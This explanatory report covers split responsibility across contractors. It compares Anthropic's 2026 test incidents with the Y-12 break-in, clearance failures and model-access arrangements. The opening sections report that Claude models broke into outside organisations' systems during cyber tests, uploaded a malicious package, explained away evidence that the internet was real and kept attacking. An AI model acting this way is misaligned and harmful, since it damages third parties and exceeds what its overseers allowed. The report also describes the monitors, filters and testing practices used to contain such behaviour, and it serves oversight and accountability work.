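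| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test. Neither firm notices. |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later finds first takes place. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own test records, finds signs of internet access and stops all cyber evaluations. |
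| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to contact the three organisations, one of which it cannot reach at first. |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incidents. |
| August | Anthropic discovers test records that its first search missed, and finds the January incident in them. |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes the practices it now asks of outside testers. |
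| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and concludes that the models' behaviour was also at fault. |

The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. Neither firm had known the connection was open, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. A public software registry automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but the removal did not lead either firm to discover the open connection.

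Anthropic started its review because of a rival's disclosure. Assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, led it to the fourth incident, whose records its automated search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

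### Who was supposed to close the connection

Anthropic has described the cause both as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular over internet access and as a "misconfiguration". The first term suggests that the firms never properly settled whether the environment should have internet access, while the second suggests that Irregular knew the connection should be closed and made a mistake. Press accounts mostly adopted the second version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta* reported that OpenAI did the same when it disclosed incidents of its own.

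Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is consistent with both versions. Irregular writes that it provided internet access unintentionally, but also that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. To prevent misunderstandings, it plans to work with its customers on a clearer way to document each test's setup and assumptions, which suggests the earlier documentation was not clear enough. The two firms also differ on the extent of the problem. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios.

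Without the contract, it is hard to be sure who had the duty to close the connection, but there is better evidence about the duty to check it. Anthropic's July report lists precautions that would have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran, and says both firms could have read the records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes a process for verifying that an environment is closed among the things the company had needed. Irregular may therefore have been responsible for closing the connection and done it badly, but no one seems to have been responsible for checking it.

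In the same August report, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. From April it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had tightened controls on its own systems. But this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

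Irregular says the fault was hard to spot because laboratories usually want results within 48 to 72 hours and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. The incidents also occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. These difficulties are real, but monitoring was still possible. Within about a month of the disclosure, Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave its environment and alerts a person. In September it reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A failure is easier to catch once there are examples of it, but neither firm seems to have taken on the job of monitoring earlier.

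### The part played by the model

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It changed its view after a fuller investigation and now describes two faults in the models' behaviour: a tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. In one experiment, researchers edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

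This changes how responsibility is divided. Irregular could have closed the connection, but only Anthropic could train the model, and its pre-release testing had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had also told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, an assumption it had not verified. In August, Anthropic suggested that this false statement may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

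Anthropic's own filters could have stopped the attacks even with the connection open. The company found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It had a good reason to leave such filters off during a test of raw ability, but their absence made it more important that the connection be closed and gave Anthropic more reason to check that it was.

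### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the setup before each evaluation.
- Before testing starts, have the model try to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it outside the test.
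- State in the prompt which systems the model may touch, and write "do not access the internet" instead of "you have no internet access".
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester are supposed to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. Anthropic applies the same practices to its own tests. It has resumed outside testing.

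The list deals better with a duty that nobody had than with one that a tester has accepted and then neglects. Since the practices are for the testers, the duty to verify the setup presumably falls on them, and nothing in the list requires Anthropic to repeat the check. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, but if that does not include checking the actual connection, Anthropic could again rely on a setting it has not verified.

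METR agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote for METR in October, was a separate exercise.

### The break-in at Y-12

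Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists cut their way into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They spray-painted slogans on the building where the United States keeps most of its bomb-grade uranium. No guard saw them in person until they had cut through the three fences around the building.

The site belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Energy Department, which had hired two prime contractors to protect it. B&W Y-12 managed the site and maintained the cameras and alarms, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract. According to the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), this division made it harder to manage security as a whole and gave the two firms conflicting priorities.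 Only the NNSA had a contract with both firms, so it was responsible for coordinating their work.

B&W and the guards each relied on the other. When a camera or sensor failed, B&W could leave it unrepaired as long as there was a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm went off. But the guards used cameras to judge whether an alarm was real. Nobody told them at the start of a shift which equipment was out of order, and they often found out only when they tried to use it. A fixed camera covering the area of the break-in had been out of service for about six months. When the intruders beat on the building's wall with a hammer, guards mistook them for maintenance workers, who, the guards said, often turned up unannounced at night.

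Y-12 was only partly an interface failure, because B&W knew about the broken equipment and was clearly responsible for repairing it. The failure was mainly that B&W did not do its own job. It had rated the cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a similar plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical. The periodic tests at Y-12 were also too shallow. They checked only that a device was sending a signal, and missed another broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

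B&W and the federal officials on site both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither worked out how the faults together affected security. The officials told the inspector general that, under the NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment, they could not make B&W carry out repairs. One had instructions not to evaluate how the contractors did their work. The site office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and the NNSA based its high ratings on those reports, so a contractor's favorable assessment of itself could look as if the site office and the NNSA had each independently confirmed it.

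An earlier mistake at Y-12 is a clearer example of two firms failing to communicate. In 2006 the inspector general found that the firing slots in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard contractor had a chance to send the managing contractor the right measurements before construction but did not.

### How the Y-12 contracts changed

Within about a month of the break-in, the NNSA moved the guard contract under B&W, which turned WSI from a prime contractor into a subcontractor. At the end of September, the NNSA recommended that B&W drop WSI and run the guard force itself. WSI's top managers at the site had already lost their posts, and the NNSA had reassigned three federal officials with security duties (Huotari, 2012, *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract*). B&W took over at the end of October and hired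 560 WSI employees (Huotari, 2012, *Y-12 guard transition complete*), so many of the same people continued to guard the site.

B&W also lost the site. In July 2014 a team led by the engineering company Bechtel took over both Y-12 and Pantex, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *B&W Y-12 and 14 Years in Oak Ridge, part 2* (2014). The team included a security contractor, SOC. The break-in does not fully explain the change, because the NNSA was already preparing to award the combined contract in September 2012.

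It is unclear how much the mergers improved security. According to Oak Ridge Today, B&W's head of security said in October 2012 that performance was already better, but B&W was not a neutral judge. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a later inspector general's report, which found that the site's security system still needed extensive re-engineering after more than $50 million of upgrades. This doesn't prove that the mergers failed, because an upgrade programme was under way before them.

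A second scandal showed that putting one contractor in charge creates its own problem. In late August 2012 an Energy Department inspector found a test, with its answers, in a guard supervisor's patrol car the night before guards were to take it. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the inspectors had sent the test to B&W and the NNSA's site office so they could check its accuracy. B&W forwarded it to WSI, whose supervisors passed it round as a study aid. The federal security official at the site did not think it was his role to comment on the test, so a contractor was left to review a test of its own performance.

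WSI's staff denied any intent to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe. The NNSA blamed a contractor official for abusing the trust placed in reviewers, and denied that its own hands-off oversight had contributed. By the end of August B&W was responsible for the guards as well as the equipment, so it had a stake in how well the guards performed. When one firm is responsible for the whole job, someone outside that firm has to test its work.

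### Would one firm have done better?

All four of Anthropic's serious incidents happened in environments built by the same outside firm. The search of 481 million transcripts, which covered much of the company's own training and testing, found no others as serious. This is the best evidence that dividing the work was to blame.

But a single firm can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic examined recent tests it had run itself and found that models had made use of various misconfigured environments, though none of these cases led to a break-in to outside systems. At Y-12, one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside, and another failed to notice the intruders on his camera screen. Both guards worked for WSI, so the division between WSI and B&W does not explain either error. A shared understanding of the setup is not enough either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body,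 deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

Similar incidents involving Irregular's other customers also count against blaming a misunderstanding between two particular firms. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google later confirmed a similar case from May, according to a press report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Irregular could have made one mistake that affected all four laboratories, or each laboratory could have misunderstood the setup in the same way. Either way, all four had relied on Irregular's environments without discovering in time that the connection was open.

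Dividing the work probably did more to hide these mistakes than to cause them. Inside one firm, the person who writes the prompt can ask the person who set up the network whether it is closed. With two firms, that question may have to go through managers on both sides, and each firm may see only its own records. Large firms can have the same problem between departments, so the two arrangements differ only in degree. Measuring that difference would require comparing how often in-house and outside tests are misconfigured, and Anthropic has not published those rates.

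Some faults appear only when different contractors' programs are used together. In a Navy test of drone boats, software from two contractors did not work together. Each contractor can test its own program thoroughly and still miss such a fault, so the Navy has to test the two together or hire someone to do so. A single supplier would also need to run that test, but it would already have both programs.

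Anthropic uses outside testers because they offer a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent. Bringing all testing in-house would lose both advantages, along with an outside firm's ability to trace a fault from one customer to another. After Anthropic raised the problem, Irregular reviewed its logs and found that the same scenario had affected other laboratories, which no laboratory's own team could have done. But one mistake by a shared tester can also affect all its customers, and *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (The Next Web, 2026) called the arrangement a single point of failure.

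Outside reviews also exposed problems that insiders had missed. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR, before METR had investigated anything. At Y-12, the inspector found the leaked test two days after the inspection began. But when the same Energy Department office examined Y-12 in May 2012, it reviewed only the alarm system and reported a high probability that the site would detect intruders. An agency that hires an outside tester should therefore make sure the tester can examine how the firms' work fits together, as well as each firm's own part.

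## Security clearance and insider risk when staff belong to many firms

A tester who examines how several firms' work fits together needs access to all of it, and so becomes one more person who could leak or sabotage it. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by carelessness. For classified work, the main American safeguard is the security clearance. The government grants a facility clearance when it finds that a firm may have access to classified information, and a personnel clearance when it finds that a person may have access up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret.

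The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for contractors. The Department of Defense (2020) turned the manual into a regulation and added reporting duties for every cleared contractor employee. Five government bodies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, act as security agencies, each enforcing the rules for its own contractors.

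### How a firm gets a clearance

Suppose the search tool from the earlier example will handle Secret reports. The integrator already has a Secret facility clearance, but the laboratory has none. Most of the steps it must go through are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*:

1. The agency or the integrator sponsors the laboratory, which cannot apply for itself. The laboratory must need access for a genuine government requirement.
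2. The security agency checks that the laboratory is organised under American law, is located in the United States and has a record of integrity in its business dealings.
3. The security agency reviews foreign ownership, control and influence.
4. The laboratory names a senior manager who answers for security, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. All of them need personnel clearances at the firm's level. Other people with power over the firm need clearances too, unless the security agency lets the board formally exclude them from classified information.
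5. The security agency decides whether to clear the laboratory. It decides separately whether the laboratory can store classified material on its own premises.

Under the foreign-ownership review, a firm is ineligible for clearance if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose secrets or harm the contract. It remains ineligible until it adopts protections that satisfy the security agency, such as an arrangement in which American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. A laboratory that has raised money abroad may still be eligible if the foreign stake is small and carries no such power.

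Once the laboratory is cleared, it can sponsor its cloud host for a clearance. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if it never handles classified material. An integrator cleared only for Secret work therefore cannot be the prime contractor on a project where the cloud host needs a Top Secret clearance.

The testing firm in the example uses testers from a staffing agency. It cannot request clearances for them, because a firm can do so only for its own employees and consultants. The staffing agency needs its own facility clearance and security officer, so at least two firms hold information about each tester.

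### How a person gets a clearance

A tester's clearance starts with the staffing agency, which must determine that the job requires access to classified information. The agency must keep its requests for clearances to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. The tester fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as past addresses, jobs, debts, arrests and foreign contacts. The agency's security officer checks that the answers are complete, but may not use them for any other purpose.

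Investigators then check records and, where necessary, interview people. They investigate more deeply for a Top Secret clearance than for a Secret one. At adjudication, government officials weigh the results against common guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money problems, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. They grant eligibility only if access is clearly consistent with national security. The government tells the employer the decision but keeps the investigative file.

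An eligible tester must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that the work requires the particular information, before seeing any of it. A clearance at the right level therefore does not entitle a tester of the search function to browse the agency's other databases.

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every five or ten years, depending on their clearance level. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which automated checks can turn up a new arrest or debt at any time. Agencies also accept one another's clearance decisions. If a cleared tester moves to another contractor, the new employer can normally rely on the existing clearance without a new investigation. This saves months but carries forward any mistake in the original investigation.

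A clearance is a judgement that someone can be trusted with secrets. It is weak evidence of technical competence, which the process does not test, and of safe conduct. A cleared engineer may still leave a test environment connected to the internet, as happened in Anthropic's tests, or become dangerous after the investigation ends.

### How security duties pass down the chain

Security requirements reach subcontractors partly through a standard flow-down clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which requires the prime contractor to follow the security manual and to put the same terms into every subcontract that involves classified access. The prime contractor also gives each of these subcontractors a form with the level of access and instructions for protecting the material. Subcontractors do the same for the tier below them.

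Unlike most flow-down clauses, the manual creates a direct relationship between the government and every cleared firm. The security agency can inspect the cloud host even though the host has no contract with the agency. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, these inspections recur, can be unannounced and can cover all areas under the firm's control. The firm must also inspect itself every year, and a senior manager must certify the result.

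A firm must also report adverse information about a cleared employee, such as signs of untrustworthiness or of an insider threat, directly to the government. This duty continues after the employee leaves. If the employee works at a government site, the site's security contact gets a copy of the report. Prime contractors and their subcontractors must also report each other directly to the government if the other cannot protect classified information.

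Reporting duties are weaker between firms. A subcontractor must tell its prime contractor when it reports certain changes or problems affecting its own clearance or its protection of secrets. The rule does not clearly cover reports about one employee's conduct, so an integrator could keep someone on the job without knowing that their employer had reported them.

### Why warning signs scatter

Every cleared firm must run an insider-threat programme that gathers, combines and reports signs that someone may cause harm. President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up such programmes in 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked a large collection of government documents to WikiLeaks. The Defense Department extended the requirement to contractors in 2016, and the Information Security Oversight Office later added it to its *National Industrial Security Program* directive.

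Combining the signs is difficult when several organisations hold them. In the search-tool example, the evidence about one tester might be divided like this:

| Organisation | What it is likely to see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing agency (employer) | Complaints, absences, strange behaviour on a work trip | Activity on the agency's computers |
| Testing firm (directs the work) | Quarrels, poor work, unusual requests | The tester's record with earlier employers |
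| Agency (host site) | Door records, searches, large downloads | Behaviour away from the site |
| Government vetting office | Arrests, debts, past investigations | Daily conduct at work |

Keeping an employer's checks separate from the host site's logs can make real threats harder to identify. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 cleared people will cause serious harm, and an employer's checks flag 90% of those ten and 1% of everyone else. The checks will flag nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged are real threats. Few firms would suspend someone on those odds. If checks of the host site's logs are equally accurate and their errors are independent of the employer's, about eight dangerous people and only about ten harmless ones would be flagged by both. Someone flagged by both would then have about a 45% chance of being a real threat.

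The numbers are invented, and in practice mistakes are often related. A divorce, for instance, can cause both odd behaviour at work and late-night logins. But the calculation shows why an organisation that sees only one sign may reasonably do nothing, and why pooling information can help even if nobody becomes more observant.

Employers also have reasons not to share what they see. Making a report can lose them an employee whose work a customer is paying for, and may provoke a privacy complaint. The regulation bars contractors from reporting rumour or innuendo. According to the regulation, courts have protected contractors from defamation claims over reports the government requires, but a firm that is unsure whether its evidence is more than rumour may also doubt that it would be protected.

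### The Navy Yard shooting

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician, shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard, a naval headquarters complex. He had a valid pass and a Secret clearance. His employer, The Experts, was a subcontractor to Hewlett-Packard on a contract to update Navy computers.

Alexis had received the clearance in 2008 as a sailor. Investigators found a 2004 arrest in Seattle that he had left off his questionnaire, but they did not obtain the police report, and their summary did not mention that he had shot out a car's tyres. The clearance was still valid when he became a contractor.

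In August 2013, while working in Newport, Rhode Island, Alexis said that people were following him and sending voices through the walls. The Experts withdrew his access to classified information for about two days. The Navy's investigation, published in March 2014, found that the company had spoken to his mother, who described earlier paranoia. Managers still decided that they had only rumour and innuendo, and restored his access without telling the government.

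Other organisations besides The Experts also had warnings about Alexis. Newport police had answered a call from him and sent their report to the police at the local naval station, but nobody reviewed his clearance as a result. Hewlett-Packard, the prime contractor, ended its contract with The Experts over how the company had responded to the warning signs. The Experts replied that a Hewlett-Packard manager had closely supervised Alexis in Newport, so Hewlett-Packard knew just as much.

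This was mainly a failure to perform an existing duty. The manual in force in 2013 required contractors to report adverse information, and the Navy concluded that Alexis would have lost his access if it had been reported. Losing access might not have stopped him from attacking somewhere else.

The shooting helped bring about continuous vetting and a Defense Department centre that analyses reports of insider threats. The government also cut the number of people eligible for access to classified information, from about 5.1 million in October 2013 to 4.5 million a year later. But the manual still contains the instruction not to report rumour, so an employer in the same position today would have to make the same judgement. Continuous vetting would, though, give the government a better chance of learning about a police record without the employer's help.

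### USIS and the skipped reviews

US Investigations Services (USIS), the company that investigated Alexis in 2007, was itself a contractor. It was then the largest supplier of background investigations to the Office of Personnel Management, which handled most federal vetting. In January 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS of sending the office at least 665,000 investigations without the quality review its contract required, and of presenting them as complete. These were about 40% of the cases it submitted between March 2008 and September 2012.

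According to the complaint, USIS managers knew about the practice and used it to meet revenue targets, while the office paid for reviews that had not taken place. The agencies that granted clearances based on these files had even less direct knowledge of the facts. Skipping a review saved USIS money, and most of the harm from a bad clearance would fall on others, which is the incentive problem Holmström described.

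The case began with a suit by a former USIS manager, Blake Percival, who said the company had fired him for refusing to release unfinished files. In 2015 USIS's parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. It did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the facts. The accusation does not explain the mistake about Alexis, because he was investigated before the period covered by the complaint.

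USIS had also held a contract to help the personnel office with its final checks, so its staff might review files their colleagues had prepared. In February 2014 the office reserved the final quality review for federal employees. The Defense Department took over most background investigations in 2019, but contractors still do much of the fieldwork.

### Edward Snowden and Harold Martin

Edward Snowden had been an employee of the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton for less than three months when he gave journalists secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee review found that he had begun mass downloads in July 2012, while working at the NSA for another contractor, Dell. When Booz Allen hired him, it could not see what he had been doing on the NSA's computers.

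Reuters reported that Booz Allen's recruiters noticed discrepancies in Snowden's account of his education but hired him anyway. USIS had reinvestigated him in 2011. According to the Wall Street Journal, a government review later found that USIS had not properly checked his account of a past security violation and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend.

The NSA had the best chance of detecting Snowden's copying because it ran the network. Reuters reported that the NSA's Hawaii site, where he worked, had not yet installed newer software for spotting such activity. Afterwards the NSA began requiring two people for some sensitive work by system administrators. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had made only partial progress and had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access.

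Harold Martin, who also worked for Booz Allen, went undetected for much longer. He took classified material home for about two decades and kept some of it in his car and a garden shed. Between 1993 and his arrest in August 2016, he worked for at least seven companies, which assigned him to several government agencies. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and received a nine-year prison sentence. Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of the material to anyone else.

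The New York Times reported that Martin had kept his clearance despite a drink-driving arrest, unpaid taxes and an episode in which he posed as a police officer. Such facts belong in a vetting file, but the evidence of theft was at the agencies where he worked, and each of his employers saw only part of his career. No single rule change can be traced to his case, although continuous vetting is meant to catch new arrests and debts like his.

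The government already had direct power to investigate both men and control their access. To prevent copying, limits on what one person can download seem more useful than closer supervision by the employer, which may not be able to see the system. The Navy Yard case, however, supports closer supervision by the employer, because there the employer had the clearest warning.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

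Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, even though the Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025, nearly a decade after it began. An engineer abroad described a task to a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, who copied the engineer's commands into the government system.

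The escorts had the right clearances but often lacked the skill to understand the commands they were pasting. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers and could not tell whether a command was malicious. Microsoft said that escorts received training, and a former vice president said that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica documented a serious weakness but did not report a breach resulting from it.

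Knowledge of the arrangement was scattered among the parties:

- Microsoft knew where the engineers were. A project manager involved in hiring escorts around 2016 says they warned Microsoft that people on such low pay might not have the "right eyes" for the job.
- Insight Global, a staffing contractor, supplied some of the escorts and said it assessed their technical skills.
- Kratos was the assessor that Microsoft paid to check its security. Microsoft says it demonstrated the process to Kratos, which did not say whether its staff knew that the engineers could be foreign.
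- The Defense Department's IT agency accepted a 125-page security plan that mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel", but not foreign engineers or China.

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice, but ProPublica obtained the plan, dated February 2025, and reported that it lacked those details. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Department, said that officials had failed to ask "the perfect question". Both explanations may be right. The plan did disclose that unscreened people would get supervised access, so a careful reader could have asked who they were, but Microsoft already knew who they were.

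Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never have access to the Department's systems, ProPublica reported. The narrower rule that followed in September 2025 bars personnel from adversarial countries and requires escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to, according to ProPublica. Cloud companies must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country and the commands they run. The technical skill requirement is the most important change for AI work, because a cleared supervisor may understand much less than the researcher whose code they are reviewing.

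### Who has a clearance at an AI laboratory

The industrial security rules protect classified information. A commercial model does not become classified simply because the government later uses it, so most of the people who train one need no clearance, although the laboratory's engineers who work on the classified network do. A researcher who tampered with the model during training could therefore affect a classified system without having gone through government vetting.

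No large AI laboratory appears to have published how many of its staff hold security clearances. An OpenAI job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that obtains clearances and other government approvals for employees on classified programmes, which indicates a continuing need for cleared staff.

Theft is a particular concern because model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied. Anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model, and cancelling the thief's clearance will not recover the copy. The laboratories have begun to use their own version of the need-to-know rule. Futurism describes "information tenting" at OpenAI, which limits how many employees can see or discuss sensitive projects. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited people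 from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. The company has also warned investors that people apply for jobs there under false identities.

These private controls have been uneven. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. A court filing accuses him of using an internal AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. The accusations have not been proven.

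Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI responded that the repository contains only part of its code and no model weights, and that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. Even so, broad permissions are more dangerous than they used to be when an AI tool can search everything an employee is allowed to open.

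### The case for clearing more people

The government can check things that an employer cannot, such as intelligence reports about a candidate's foreign contacts. Private vetting also has legal limits. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that gives job applicants the right to request copies of certain background reports. A witness told the Senate that this can prevent companies from running foreign-influence checks, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shown to the candidate. If the government did the vetting, it could keep the evidence to itself and advise the laboratory on access.

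Clearance would also let officials share classified warnings with the people they concern, and would place those people under continuous vetting. The government would still have a file on a cleared employee who changed firms, which would be useful in an industry where researchers move often and testers may work for several laboratories.

Government policy has so far mostly relied on cooperation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with personnel vetting. MeriTalk describes a Senate bill that would have the NSA recommend ways, including vetting, to reduce insider threats at AI developers. The October 2026 bill that Vincent described would also require large AI contractors to tell the Defense Department who has access to their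 weights.

A more demanding proposal arose from AI's success at finding weaknesses in encryption. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that in December 2026 the NSA was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It was unclear whether the proposal would be binding or who would enforce it. Governments have rarely required clearances for theoretical science. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that industry and independent experts thought restricting the research would harm national security.

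Alexis, Snowden and Martin all had clearances. Their cases show that vetting can fail, but not how often it succeeds, because the people it kept out never had the chance to do harm. A laboratory that relied on vetting alone would repeat a known mistake, but these failures are not a reason to do without clearances.

### Lost talent, secrecy and people who report problems

A broad clearance requirement would exclude many of the researchers who build frontier models. Non-citizens cannot normally obtain a personnel clearance. In rare cases the government can grant limited access to someone with unusual and urgently needed skills, but not to Top Secret or intelligence information. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not get a clearance is lower, since many have become citizens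 and some are Americans who studied abroad, but excluding the rest would probably still slow a laboratory down.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Although this was an export control rather than a clearance rule, a citizenship requirement for frontier research would affect those foreign employees similarly and might last much longer.

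Secrecy can also keep safety problems from the people who could fix them. Anthropic found the break-ins during its own tests because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a similar incident. If OpenAI's tests had been classified, Anthropic might have learned about the danger later or not at all, unless an official had passed on a warning. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new government process for advanced AI were already confidential. Some details of a dangerous flaw need protection, but an agency could keep those secret and still send every laboratory a general description of the failure.

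People who report safety problems have less protection in classified work. They cannot lawfully take classified evidence to a journalist, and must use approved channels such as an inspector general or Congress. The manual also provides for government hotlines that contractor staff can use without fear of reprisal. But a person who loses a clearance usually loses the job that depends on it. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Congress has since banned retaliation through clearances, but such cases are reviewed mostly within the executive branch.

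The main law protecting whistleblowers at defence contractors excludes much intelligence work. Congress added separate protection for intelligence contractors in January 2018, more than four years after Snowden's disclosures. Blake Percival was better placed than many cleared employees would be, because he could describe USIS's skipped reviews in a lawsuit without revealing secrets about a weapon or a model. A laboratory employee who found that a classified model had concealed its behaviour during a test might not be able to explain the problem to a lawyer without a clearance.

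Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause, instead of clearing everyone or excluding foreigners. Most employees would need only basic screening. People who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would also answer questions about travel, money and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would undergo the deepest checks. A laboratory would probably still have to keep Chinese nationals, for example, out of some weapons-related tests, because American policy is to deny licences to share military technical data with them.

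Projects would lose fewer talented people under graduated vetting than under a general clearance requirement, and more research could stay open. Graduated vetting would work best alongside technical limits, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer of weights, because vetting can miss someone who is a risk, and someone who passes can become one later. In a chain of contractors, the level of vetting would have to depend on what a person can access, not on who employs them. An administrator at the cloud host who can copy the weights would need the most thorough checks, even though the host is a second-tier subcontractor and the agency may never have dealt with it.

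## Who may run, change or withdraw the model

A cloud administrator who can copy a model's weights may have no say over how soldiers use the model, while the laboratory that trained it may be unable to see what they ask it. Contracts often cover both positions with the word "access", which can bundle five separate powers:

- holding the weights, which means having a complete copy of the model;
- running the model, which means supplying the computers and deciding who may send it prompts;
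- changing the model, by retraining it, replacing it with a new version, or altering the instructions and filters around it;
- seeing how people use it, by reading their prompts and its answers;
- stopping it, for one user or for everyone.

Even without any of these powers, the laboratory in the search-tool example could write a contract that forbids analysts to build profiles of American citizens. But to notice a breach, it would have to see how analysts use the tool, and to end one, it would have to stop or change the model.

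### Three places to run a model

Who has each power depends largely on whose computers run the model. The table shows a typical division, which a contract can alter.

| Power | Laboratory's own systems | Cloud company's classified network | Government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | Laboratory | Cloud company has a copy | Government has a copy |
| Run the model | Laboratory | Cloud company, for users the agency admits | Government |
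| Change it | Laboratory, at any time | Laboratory trains new versions, agency decides whether to install them | Government, as far as its licence allows |
| See its use | Laboratory and customer | Agency, and the cloud company if the agency permits | Government |
| Stop it | Laboratory or customer | Agency or cloud company | Government |
| Detect misuse | Laboratory and customer | Agency, perhaps the cloud company | Government's own supervisors and inspectors |

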